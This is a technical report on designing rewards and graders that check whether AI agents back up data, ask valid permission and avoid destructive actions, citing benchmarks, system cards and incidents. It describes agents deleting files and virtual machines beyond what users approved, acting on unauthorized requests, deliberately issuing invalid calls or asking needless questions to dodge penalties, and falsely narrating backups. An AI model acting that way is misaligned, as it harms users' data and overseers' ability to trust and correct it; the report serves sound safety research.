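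Dhuri considers the agent's reading defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of any ambiguous requirement. All 11 steps would probably pass a strict check for testing, and they should, since the agent tested what it had built. More testing would not have revealed the disagreement, because the agent wrote its tests from the same reading as its code. Asking the user could have settled it, but Codex CLI did not ask for a decision in any of its 108 steps.

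## Checking that permission was asked and given

Permission is harder to check than a backup or a test because it involves a second person. The grader has to check what the agent asked, who answered, and whether the agent then did what that person approved. A naive check looks for a question before the destructive command and a reply that contains "yes". An agent can pass this check with a request that no data owner would consider asking for permission.

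### The conditions of valid permission

Permission is valid if it meets all the conditions in this table. A log is enough to check some of them, but others require a person or a model judge to interpret language.

| Condition | What a log can establish | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked before acting | The times of the request, the answer and the act | Nothing |
| The person who answered was entitled to decide | The account that answered, compared with a list of owners | A policy that describes the authority only in words |
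| The request named the action and its object | Whether both match the later command, if the request has fields for them | What "the old data" or "tidy up" refers to |
| The request was truthful about the consequences | Whether stated facts, such as a backup, match the environment | Whether the request left out something the owner would have wanted to know |
| The person answered yes | The option chosen, if the answer has fixed options | Replies such as "yes, once the report is out" |
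| The act stayed within the approved scope | Whether the command and its effects match the request | How far a general approval reaches |

In temporal logic, the testable part resembles the rule for backups:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall a\,\Big(\text{act}(a) \rightarrow \exists r\,\exists p\,\big[\text{covers}(r,a) \wedge \text{owner}(p,a) \wedge \mathbf{Y}\big(\neg\text{void}(r)\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{yes}(p,r)\big)\big]\Big)$$

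Here $a$ is an action that needs permission, $r$ is a request and $p$ is a person. The request must name the action and its object, and $p$ must be entitled to decide and must have said yes. The approval must not have become void since then, which happens if the owner withdraws it, the facts stated in the request change, or an earlier action uses it up. The rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested required only that some approval came before the action. The formula doesn't cover whether the request was truthful, because the grader has to check that by comparing the request's content with the environment.

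It is easy to overlook whether the person making a request is entitled to make it. The benchmark in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow a long policy document. In one task, a message tells the agent to process an employee's departure, but the sender lacks the authority that the policy requires. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure on Slack, even though it had already retrieved all the facts it needed to determine that it should hold and escalate the request. A program could catch this by comparing the sender's account in the service log with a list of people who may order a departure.

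Sometimes the person who gives permission has authority over only part of the decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a customer's own limits from business rules in *Authorization Closure Graph*, a system that tracks what a user has authorized. An airline passenger can raise a price cap they set earlier, but can't waive the airline's cancellation rules. Permission is also harder to check when one agent delegates work to another. The instruction arrives as a user message, so the second agent's task looks fully authorized, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The grader therefore has to trace the permission back to a person.

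### Four requests to drop a table

In the customer-table example, the policy requires the data owner's approval. Suppose the agent writes to the owner, the owner replies "yes", and the agent then acts:

| Request | What the agent does after the yes | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| "May I drop `customers_v1`, the obsolete customer table? It has 48,210 rows. I restored the copy in `/backup/v1.sql` to check that it works." | Drops `customers_v1` | None |
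| "Can I go ahead with the database cleanup?" | Drops `customers_v1` | The request names neither the action nor the table |
| "May I drop `customers_v1`? We can restore it at any time." (The backup command had failed.) | Drops `customers_v1` | The request understates the effect |
| The same as the first | Drops `customers_v1`, then `customers_v2`, which it takes for a duplicate | The second deletion is outside the approved scope |

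The naive check passes all four. The vague request also leads to the right end state, so an outcome reward gives it full credit, although the owner may have meant only temporary files. Anthropic describes a similar case from its incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

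The third request contains a false claim that a program can detect by running a restore test. Without its second sentence, the request would contain nothing false, but the owner might still assume that a backup existed. The designer can prevent this omission by requiring every deletion request to state whether a working copy exists.

The state diff catches the fourth case because `customers_v2` is gone. Comparing what the agent did with what it asked to do is still useful, because it also catches an agent that deletes more than was approved when the extra deletion is harmless.

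Models have difficulty judging the scope of permission from free text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier built on a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had written as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorize overwriting the branch's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's text, so the agent can't argue that the user has already approved. A grader needs to read the request, but it can ignore the agent's later claims about what the owner allowed.

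People disagree about such cases too. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people label 120 customer-service runs using the policy, the conversation and the database changes. After a meeting to align their criteria, they agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 74% of runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. The same study found 11 runs in which the agent made a database change that the policy did not allow. The main model judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the conversation it received. The strongest judge passed six. When Im added the policy document, that judge failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

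### A structured confirmation tool

A designer can avoid much of this interpretation by giving the agent a confirmation tool that records the action, the object and the answer in separate fields. For the third request above, the tool might store:

```json
{
  "asked_of": "data_owner",
  "time_asked": "14:02:40",
  "action": "DROP TABLE",
  "object": "shop.customers_v1",
  "object_version": 0,
  "rows_lost": 48210,
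  "working_backup": null,
  "answer": "allow_once",
  "time_answered": "14:06:12"
}
```

The agent supplies the action and the object, and the environment fills in the rest. The owner therefore sees that no working backup exists, even if the agent believes one does. This follows *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which recommends that an approval prompt show the exact action a monitor recorded, not the agent's paraphrase. The paper also recommends quoting the user's original restriction and stating the combined effect of the pending action and earlier steps. For example, an agent may have permission to copy a customer list into a report and to email reports to a supplier, but the two steps together send customer data outside the company.

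With this record, a program can reject the fourth case by comparing each `DROP TABLE` command with the object field. The vague request can't occur, because the tool rejects any request without an object. The owner can still approve the third request, but will have the right information when deciding.

A user who approves an exact command has not always approved its consequences. Wang and colleagues give the example of a passenger who pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate and loses the remaining $152 because it is not refundable. A request for approval can accurately name the flight and payment method but leave out the loss. Their system asks for separate approval of such a consequence. When they removed that step in an evaluation on 50 airline tasks, the number of tasks with an unsafe database change rose for all three models, from 0 to 2, from 4 to 9 and from 2 to 7, though these counts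 are small.

The options in a permission prompt determine how long an approval lasts. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-ons to agents, offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny". Approval for the session stops repeated prompts but keeps the original limits on which resources the agent may use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, describes tools that also let the person edit the action before approving it. The grader then has to compare the agent's action with the edited version.

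Free text still has advantages. An owner can write "yes, but wait until the monthly report has run", which fixed options can't express unless the tool has a field for conditions. Agents in ordinary workplaces also have to ask by email or chat, and an agent trained only with a confirmation tool may not ask when the tool is missing. A training environment could include both channels, check the structured requests automatically, and have a judge review a sample of the free-text ones.

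### τ-bench's confirmation rule and its reward

A well-known benchmark requires confirmation in its policies but doesn't score it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the forerunners of the tau2-bench tasks that Advani used. Both policies tell the agent to list the details of any change to the database and obtain "explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The reward has two factors:

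$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first part of the reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The agent earns the full reward if its only database change is the correct return and its messages include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is the same whether or not the customer said yes.

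The reward therefore doesn't penalize an agent for making the right change without asking. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of a return made without confirmation, which could still score 1. The reward does penalize an agent that guesses wrong, so asking can still help when the agent is unsure what the customer wants. A policy violation results in zero reward only if it changes the final database or leaves out required information, so *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) is incorrect in stating that any violation does.

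The next version made it possible to score confirmation but did not make it standard. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept the database and communication checks and added others, including plain-language assertions about the conversation history. A designer could use one to require that the customer agreed before the return. But the new telecom tasks are scored only on the final state, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success on the airline and retail tasks by the database and communication checks alone. Wang and colleagues describe the official score the same way. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, lists interaction-sensitive rewards as future work in *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*. It released the next version, τ³-bench, in March 2026 and announced it as an expansion to voice and knowledge.

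In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, the official score counted some tasks as complete even though the agent had made an unsafe change. Without any safeguard, Gemini 3.6 Flash officially completed 36 of the 50 airline tasks, 25 of them without an unsafe change. The gap was four tasks for one of the two other models and two tasks for the other. "Unsafe" covers policy breaches as well as missing authorization, so these figures include more than skipped confirmations. Two model judges assigned the labels, and a person settled their disagreements.

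*MUA-RL* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for agents that converse with users, says τ-bench tasks require user confirmation. The benchmark's policies do require it, but training on the score alone gives a model no direct incentive to comply.

### Simulated users as a source of approval

Training needs thousands of answers to requests for permission, so a language model usually plays the customer or owner. If it approves too readily, the agent learns that a vague request works as well as a precise one. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who, without checking the features, authorized an exchange for the wrong lamp on the agent's recommendation. In another run, the customer agreed to exchange one item without knowing that the shop allows only one exchange per order, so the second item could not be exchanged. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers don't know such rules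 either, and that the agent has to allow for this. The agent's request left out a consequence, so it did not meet the conditions above even though the customer agreed.

Simulated users also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of a set of conversations for errors by the simulated user:

| Domain | Conversations with any error | Conversations with an error that prevented success |
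|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

An agent can ask a good question and still fail because the simulated user contradicts its own instructions. Each extra question gives the user another chance to do this, so a reward based only on the outcome may teach the agent to ask less. Questions also prevent some mistakes, so the net effect is uncertain, and these studies did not measure it.

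Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to tools and a simulated phone that tightly constrain what the user can do. A designer can constrain approvals similarly by letting a program decide the answer. The program stores which table is obsolete and which facts the owner would care about. It approves a precise and truthful request, returns a vague one for more detail, and rejects one that names the live table. A language model can then phrase the answer naturally. Wang and colleagues do something close to this in ClosureBench, a set of controlled cases with scripted responses and no text generation.

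The scripted owner should also refuse some reasonable requests and leave others unanswered. If the owner approves every request, the agent never practises stopping, and training can't distinguish an agent that waits for the answer from one that would have gone ahead anyway.

### What a recorded yes proves

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier engineering post. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

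An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, and during each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

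These rates show how little a yes reveals about the safety of a command. Suppose that one prompt in 100 is dangerous, that users approve 97% of the safe ones, and that they approve dangerous ones as often as the testers did. After a yes, the probability that the command is dangerous is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.97} \approx 0.0089$$

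The approval lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.9%. At the refusal rate for long sessions, it stays at almost exactly 1%.

A recorded approval still shows that the agent gave someone the chance to stop the action and waited for the answer. An agent that made a precise and truthful request has behaved carefully even if the owner approved it without reading. A reward for conduct should therefore depend on the request and on what the agent did after the answer. An agent rewarded for the approval itself would do best by finding whoever approves most readily, or by making its requests sound harmless.

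The form of the request may affect how closely people read it. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Users surely reject some of those plans because they want a different design, not because they are worried about safety. Even so, one request that describes the whole deletion, including the backup and the test afterwards, probably gets more attention than a separate prompt for every command.

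Standing permissions are even weaker evidence that a user approved a particular action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything the shell can. A grader that accepted such a rule as permission to drop a table would accept nearly every action. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, and a grader should too.

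### Asking when permission already exists

An agent can also ask for permission too often. A data owner who writes "Drop `customers_v1`; last night's copy is enough" has already named the action and the object and accepted the consequence. Asking again would waste the owner's time. If attention declines with the number of prompts, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, asking again would also make the owner less likely to read the next important request carefully.

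The grader has to count the original instruction as a possible source of permission. A version of Anthropic's classifier that received only tool calls blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Wang and colleagues offer a workable test for when the agent needs to ask again. If a customer has set a limit of 100 dollars, the agent can book an 80-dollar fare without further approval but needs approval for a 120-dollar fare. The agent should ask when the action has a consequence that the existing permission doesn't cover.

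ClosureBench compares the two kinds of error. Each case changes the user's permissions or the facts before a proposed action, and in the main test the scripted user answers at most four requests. A version that reused old approvals without checking for changes finished 25.0% of cases correctly and safely, and acted unsafely in 702 cases. A version that discarded all earlier permission and started again also scored 25.0%, because it reached the four-answer limit before it could act. Asking for everything that was missing, including items that would have followed from others, scored 69.4%, and asking only for what was necessary scored 91.7%. The researchers built these cases to test their own system, so the percentages don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

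A training environment can test for unnecessary questions with pairs of tasks that differ only in the instruction. The agent should proceed when the data owner gives the order and names the table. It should write to the owner when a colleague without authority over the data asks it to remove "the obsolete customer table". An agent that always asks would fail half of these tasks. Agents can learn to ask questions to avoid the risk of acting, as Cursor found when its coding agent did so to escape penalties.

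## Turning the checks into a reward

A check returns a result, for example that no valid backup existed when the agent dropped the table. The reward must combine this result with the agent's success at the task in a single number. With a bad formula, the agent can learn to make backups that protect nothing or to avoid risky work altogether.

### Four formulas

Let $T$ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Similarly, $B$ is 1 if the check accepts the agent's backup as valid, $V$ is 1 if the check finds a destructive command with no valid backup before it, and $D$ is 1 if the state diff shows damage at the end of the run.

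| Form | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the careful act | $R = T + \beta B$ | Adds $\beta$ for a backup |
| Penalty for its omission | $R = T - \lambda V$ | Deducts $\lambda$ for a deletion without a backup |
| Safety gate | $R = T(1 - V)$ | Cancels the whole reward for a deletion without a backup |
| Charge for damage | $R = T - \kappa D$ | Deducts $\kappa$ if the environment ends up damaged |

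The bonus, the penalty and the gate depend on what the agent did, whether or not anything went wrong. The damage charge applies only when there is damage, so an agent that skips the backup and happens to cause no damage loses no reward under it.

Suppose a task needs one destructive command, which goes wrong with probability $p = 0.01$. If it does go wrong, an agent with a backup can restore the data and finish the task, but without a backup the task fails and the damage remains. Making the backup reduces the reward by $c = 0.02$, perhaps because the designer deducts a little for every extra step. The check detects a fraction $d = 0.9$ of missing backups and accepts every valid backup.

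If the reward is $T$ alone, the agent's expected reward is $1 - c = 0.98$ with a backup and $1 - p = 0.99$ without one, so training teaches it to skip the backup. Skipping it is the right choice if a mistake leads only to one failed task. But for the shop in the customer-table example, losing the live customer records would be far worse. If the loss is as bad as $L$ failed tasks, a backup is worth making when $pL > c$, which here means $L > 2$.

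A bonus changes the agent's incentive. The agent receives $\beta$ whenever it makes a backup, and also in one run in ten when it doesn't, because the check misses 10% of omissions. The gain from backing up is

$$(1 - c + \beta) - \big[(1 - p) + (1 - d)\beta\big] = d\beta + p - c$$

which is positive when $\beta > (c - p)/d \approx 0.011$. The same comparison for the other formulas gives these results:

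| Reward | Expected with a backup | Expected without one | Backing up pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.98 | 0.99 | $p > c$, which is false here |
| Bonus, $\beta = 0.05$ | 1.03 | 0.995 | $\beta > (c-p)/d \approx 0.011$ |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.98 | 0.945 | $\lambda > (c-p)/d \approx 0.011$ |
| Safety gate | 0.98 | 0.099 | $(1-p)d > c-p$, which is true here |
| Damage charge, $\kappa = 2$ | 0.98 | 0.97 | $\kappa > c/p - 1 = 1$ |

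The example also shows why a bonus based on narration fails. If the grader adds $\beta$ to the reward for the sentence "I made a backup", the agent can write it whether or not it made one. Its expected reward is then $0.98 + \beta$ with a real backup and $0.99 + \beta$ without one, so lying gives a higher expected reward however large the bonus is. In the formula, this grader has $d = 0$. A grader that catches only some omissions can still work if the designer raises $\beta$ or $\lambda$ enough, as long as the agent can't predict which omissions the grader will miss.

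The full gate is much stronger than it needs to be here. With a partial gate, $R = T(1 - \rho V)$, backing up earns a higher expected reward than skipping the backup once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.011, so removing just over 1% of the reward would be enough. The extra strength helps if the designer has underestimated how much making a backup lowers the expected reward. But the full gate also scores a correct deletion without a backup no better than the loss of the live table, as in the four-run example in the first section. A partial gate combined with a damage charge gives those two results different scores.

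A designer can also set the penalty according to what is at stake. For the agent's incentive to match the real loss, the penalty should be

$$\lambda = \frac{p(L-1)}{d}$$

where the 1 is the failed task that the agent already pays for. A cache that the agent can rebuild in a minute has an $L$ close to 1 and needs almost no penalty, while a customer database needs a large one. A flat penalty treats them alike and so teaches the agent to back up caches.

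### When a bonus leads to pointless backups

Suppose the task is only to count the rows in `customers_v1`. Nothing is at risk, so a backup can't save the task, and it lowers the reward by 0.02. If the bonus rewards any backup, making this one raises the expected reward when $d\beta > c$, or $\beta > 0.022$. A useful backup does so once $\beta > 0.011$, so a bonus between 0.011 and 0.022 encourages useful backups but not pointless ones. This range narrows as commands go wrong less often. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it is 0.021 to 0.022, and designers don't know these quantities precisely enough to choose a bonus within it.

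Rewarding every copy makes matters worse. At $\beta = 0.05$, each extra copy adds a net 0.03 to the reward, so ten copies of the same table add 0.30. Rewarding only copies that precede a destructive command doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent can create a scratch table, back it up and drop it. To prevent this, the designer can give the bonus at most once per run and only for an object in the opening state snapshot.

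A penalty offers no such opportunities, because $V$ stays at 0 when the agent destroys nothing. In tasks where every run contains exactly one destructive command, $B = 1 - V$, so a bonus is a penalty of the same size plus a constant. Group-relative training subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant and makes the two equivalent. The penalty is usually the better choice, because the two differ mainly in tasks where a bonus would encourage waste.

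### When stopping pays

An agent that declines the task gets 0 under the penalty, the gate and the damage charge. A careful run gets 0.98, so declining is the worse choice as long as a backup is possible. But in the customer-table example, `pg_dump` failed with a permission error. If the agent can't fix the error, it has to choose between deleting without a backup and stopping to report the problem.

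With a penalty, deleting anyway gets an average reward of $0.99 - 0.9\lambda$, so stopping is better when $\lambda > 1.1$. The formula above gives the same penalty for a loss as bad as 100 failed tasks, where a 1% risk exactly cancels the value of finishing the task. With a damage charge, stopping is better only when $\kappa > 99$.

Under the gate, stopping earns nothing, while deleting anyway earns 0.099 on average because the check misses one omission in ten. When the careful route is blocked, the gate therefore gives an agent an incentive to delete anyway in the hope that the omission goes undetected, even though it looks like the strictest of the four rules.

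The designer can correct this by giving a reward $s$ greater than 0.099 for stopping. However, offering that reward in every task teaches the agent to give up on difficult ones. If a careful attempt succeeds with probability $q$, it earns $q - 0.02$ on average, so with $s = 0.3$ the agent does better to stop whenever its chance of success is below 32%. The reward for stopping should therefore apply only in tasks where stopping is right. The designer knows which tasks those are because the designer decided where the backup command will fail.

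### When every run in a group gets the same score

These thresholds apply to expected reward. In group-relative training, the agent learns from differences in reward between runs of the same task, which changes some of the conclusions.

If every run in a group deletes a table without a backup and the gate catches them all, every score is 0. The mean is also 0, so the numerator of each advantage, $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$, is 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is 0 too, but implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Each run then has an advantage of 0, and the group contributes nothing to training.

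The gate also discards what the runs could have taught about the task itself. Suppose that two of four runs drop the right table and two drop the wrong one, all without a backup:

| Reward | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gate | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.8, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

With the penalty, the agent still learns to pick the right table. Neither formula teaches it to make backups, because no sampled run includes one. If the agent makes a backup and finishes the task in 2% of runs, 85% of groups of eight runs will contain no example of this. If it does both in 20% of runs, that figure falls to 17%. A designer can raise the share of such runs by starting with demonstrations, or by starting with an instruction to make a backup and removing it later.

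When careful runs are rare, an imperfect gate can also reinforce careless ones. Suppose all eight runs in a group skip the backup. At a detection rate of 90%, the gate lets at least one successful run through in about 57% of such groups. If exactly one gets through, its advantage is +2.65, so training strongly reinforces whatever it did. If the misses are random, these effects roughly cancel out over many groups, but if the check misses every deletion inside a script, training teaches the agent to delete from scripts.

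The damage penalty works worst because careless runs rarely cause damage. Suppose four runs in a group of eight make a backup and four don't. In 96% of such groups, no careless run causes damage, so the careful runs score 0.98 and the careless ones score 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 turns this small gap into advantages of −1 for the careful runs and +1 for the careless ones. In almost all the other groups, exactly one careless run causes damage. That run's advantage can't fall below about −2.65, however large the penalty, and each careful run gets about +0.38. Averaged over all such groups, a careful run's advantage is about −0.95.

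So training would discourage backups even though they raise the expected reward. Raising the penalty for damage doesn't help, because the standard deviation grows with it. The designer could stop deducting anything for the backup, or not divide by the standard deviation, though learning from such rare events would still be slow. The designer could also plant hazards so that careless runs cause damage more often. With a very large penalty and the same mix of runs, the average advantage of a careful run becomes positive once about a quarter of the careless runs cause damage.

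### ClawEnvKit's gate and weighted checks

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a weighted set of checks. The software takes a plain-language request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty, and generates environments by writing the task, the tools and the scoring rules. It produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees. As in Claw-Eval, the agent works with simulated services that log every request on the server.

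The score, which follows Claw-Eval's, is

$$R = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \cdot \text{completion} + 0.2 \cdot \text{robustness})$$

Safety is 0 if the agent calls a forbidden action or its output contains a prohibited keyword, and 1 otherwise, so a single violation reduces the whole score to 0. Completion is a weighted sum of checks, drawn from 15 types that read the service log, the files the agent created, or the text it wrote. Robustness is the share of errors from which the agent recovered. The services inject errors at random into 25% of calls.

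One of the 15 types is a model judge, which can account for at most 55% of the weight. At that ceiling, the other checks make up only 45% of the completion score, although Li and colleagues say the ceiling keeps most of every score deterministic. Most of the total score can still be deterministic, because robustness adds to the part that doesn't depend on the judge. But average robustness was 100% for every model and harness in their evaluations, so it did little to distinguish one run from another, and the judge could determine more than half of what did distinguish them.

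Some of the remaining checks also depend on the agent's narration, since they search its output for keywords. About 270 of the 1,040 tasks (26%) use files instead of services, and their scores come from keywords, file checks and the judge. A designer who adapts this system to reward backups should score them with the file checks and give the keywords no weight. The rule on prohibited keywords also needs care, because an agent could lose its whole score by quoting a forbidden phrase when explaining a refusal.

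The software also validates each environment before accepting it. It requires at least one safety check, and it rejects an environment if a safety rule forbids an action that the scoring requires. In such an environment, no run could both complete the task and pass the gate, so training on it would produce the groups of zeros described above. As Li and colleagues describe it, the gate tests only whether the agent called a forbidden action. A designer who wanted to permit a deletion only after a backup would need the exact backup check from the earlier section.

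Li and colleagues offer the environments for training, but they only run evaluations in their experiments. Across eight models, average safety ranged from 87.3% to 93.3%, so the gate cancelled about 7% to 13% of the scores. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in different harnesses. The two harnesses with the highest completion (74.2% and 71.1%) had the lowest safety (87.5% and 87.6%), and the simplest harness had the lowest completion (about 38%) and the highest safety (95.4%). An agent that does more has more chances to break a rule, though the harnesses also differed in how they connected the agent to the services.

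A gate alone can therefore give a higher reward to an agent that attempts little. In this formula, a run that completes nothing but breaks no rule could get 0.2 for robustness, while a run that completes everything but breaks one rule gets 0.

### OpenAI's conflicting-edits training

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a conduct reward for leaving a simulated user's conflicting edits in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described the same training for that earlier model in November, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) repeated the description for GPT-5.2-Codex a month later.

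OpenAI's evaluation measures how well models preserve such edits and avoid destructive actions. The GPT-5.3-Codex score in this table comes from thezvi's newsletter article *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and the others come from OpenAI's cards.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Measures described in its card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Comparison model only |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Comparison model only |
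| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Conflicting-edits training |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Conflicting-edits training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Conflicting-edits training and additional prompting |

These scores are consistent with an effect of training, but they can't establish its size, because OpenAI did not publish results for the same model with and without the reward. Both models in the rise from 0.75 to 0.76 had received the training. The rise from 0.70 to 0.75 is closer to a before-and-after comparison, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also differed from its predecessor in other ways, such as training for tasks that run to millions of tokens. The score had already risen by 0.04 between the two comparison models. The larger rise to 0.88 may come partly from prompting that OpenAI also added to its command-line tool for GPT-5.3-Codex, so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before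 proceeding.

None of the cards describes how the grader decided whether the edits had survived, and the method affects what the agent learns. If the user changes the colour of a heading while the agent rewrites the same line of code, a program that requires the user's line to survive unchanged would fail a good merge. A search of the trace for `git reset` would pass an agent that overwrote the line with an editor. The cards also omit the size of the reward relative to the task reward and whether an agent could earn it by making no edits.

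A later evaluation measures whether the agent also does the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often models avoided overwriting the user's data, and how often they did so while completing the task correctly:

| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left it alone and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
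| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Among runs that left the user's data alone, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task correctly in only about 53% and GPT-5.5 in 50%. Measuring avoidance alone would have made GPT-5.5 look better, although the two models did equally well on the measure that combined avoidance with task success. A conduct reward also needs to include task success, because an agent can avoid overwriting files by not touching any.

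OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with additional prompts that helped them avoid overwriting data. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to maintain a strong standard without extra cautious prompting. The lower avoidance score may therefore reflect a change in prompts as well as in the model, and the card does not report the two effects separately.

### File deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol

The same card, dated 9 July 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what its users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI took the openings of internal coding sessions and had each model continue them with simulated tools, and another model labelled the results. Sol more often took actions at severity level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI found a similar increase when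 it monitored Sol's real use inside the company, though it describes the absolute rates as low.

In one internal case, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find machines with those names, it substituted three others without asking. It killed active processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected. This account is a summary by OpenAI's monitor, which is also a model. A program could have caught the error before any deletion by comparing the machines in the command with those the user named.

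Users of the released model also reported losing data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared database tables. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, reported that the agent had removed "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed an `rm -rf` command, which deletes files without moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, in which the agent works directly on the user's computer.

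OpenAI confirmed deletions "in a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company said the model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to override `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted that directory. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" that should not happen even in unprotected mode. It promised additional safeguards and a fuller account, and it updated its documentation to steer users towards safer permission modes.

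OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains the increase in severity-3 actions inside the company, but that would not necessarily explain why particular users lost their files. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the training against overwriting made such deletions more or less likely.

A damage penalty can only cover the places that the snapshots cover. If the grader copies only the project folder, an agent could delete a user's photographs from another part of the home directory and still pass. Designers can plant files like these in a training environment as hazards, so that their loss appears in the state diff.

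### Composer's clarifying questions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on real use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they collect users' responses to the current model, convert them into rewards and update the model. They can release a new version as often as every five hours. They also describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores by not doing the work.

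The first involved faulty tool calls. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid call. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The same problem could arise in a conduct grader that drops runs with incomplete records, since an agent could then escape a penalty by crashing the environment.

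In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and code it didn't write could not be penalized. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilize Composer's behaviour, but they do not publish the new formula.

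A simple invented reward produces the same behaviour. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and a question scores 0. An edit that succeeds with probability $q$ scores $2q - 1$ on average, so asking scores higher whenever $q$ is below 50%, whether the request is ambiguous or merely difficult. But a question helps only with ambiguity. Subtracting 0.2 for every question lowers the threshold to 40% but still doesn't distinguish the two cases. The designer has to penalise questions that the instructions already answer, using tasks in which the right response is known.

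OpenAI also treats this behaviour as a form of misalignment. In one of the environments it uses to test monitors for GPT-5.6, the monitor has to detect an agent that avoids a clear task by asking for confirmation that no policy requires.

Cursor computed its reward from records of edits and users' responses, and Composer exploited it without falsifying anything. Records protect against false claims of care, but they don't correct a formula that scores inaction above work. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to sustain, because people who are trying to get things done notice it. Users would probably notice unwanted questions, but they would be less likely to notice missing backups, which in the example above make no visible difference in 99 runs out of 100.

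### How to compare the two kinds of reward

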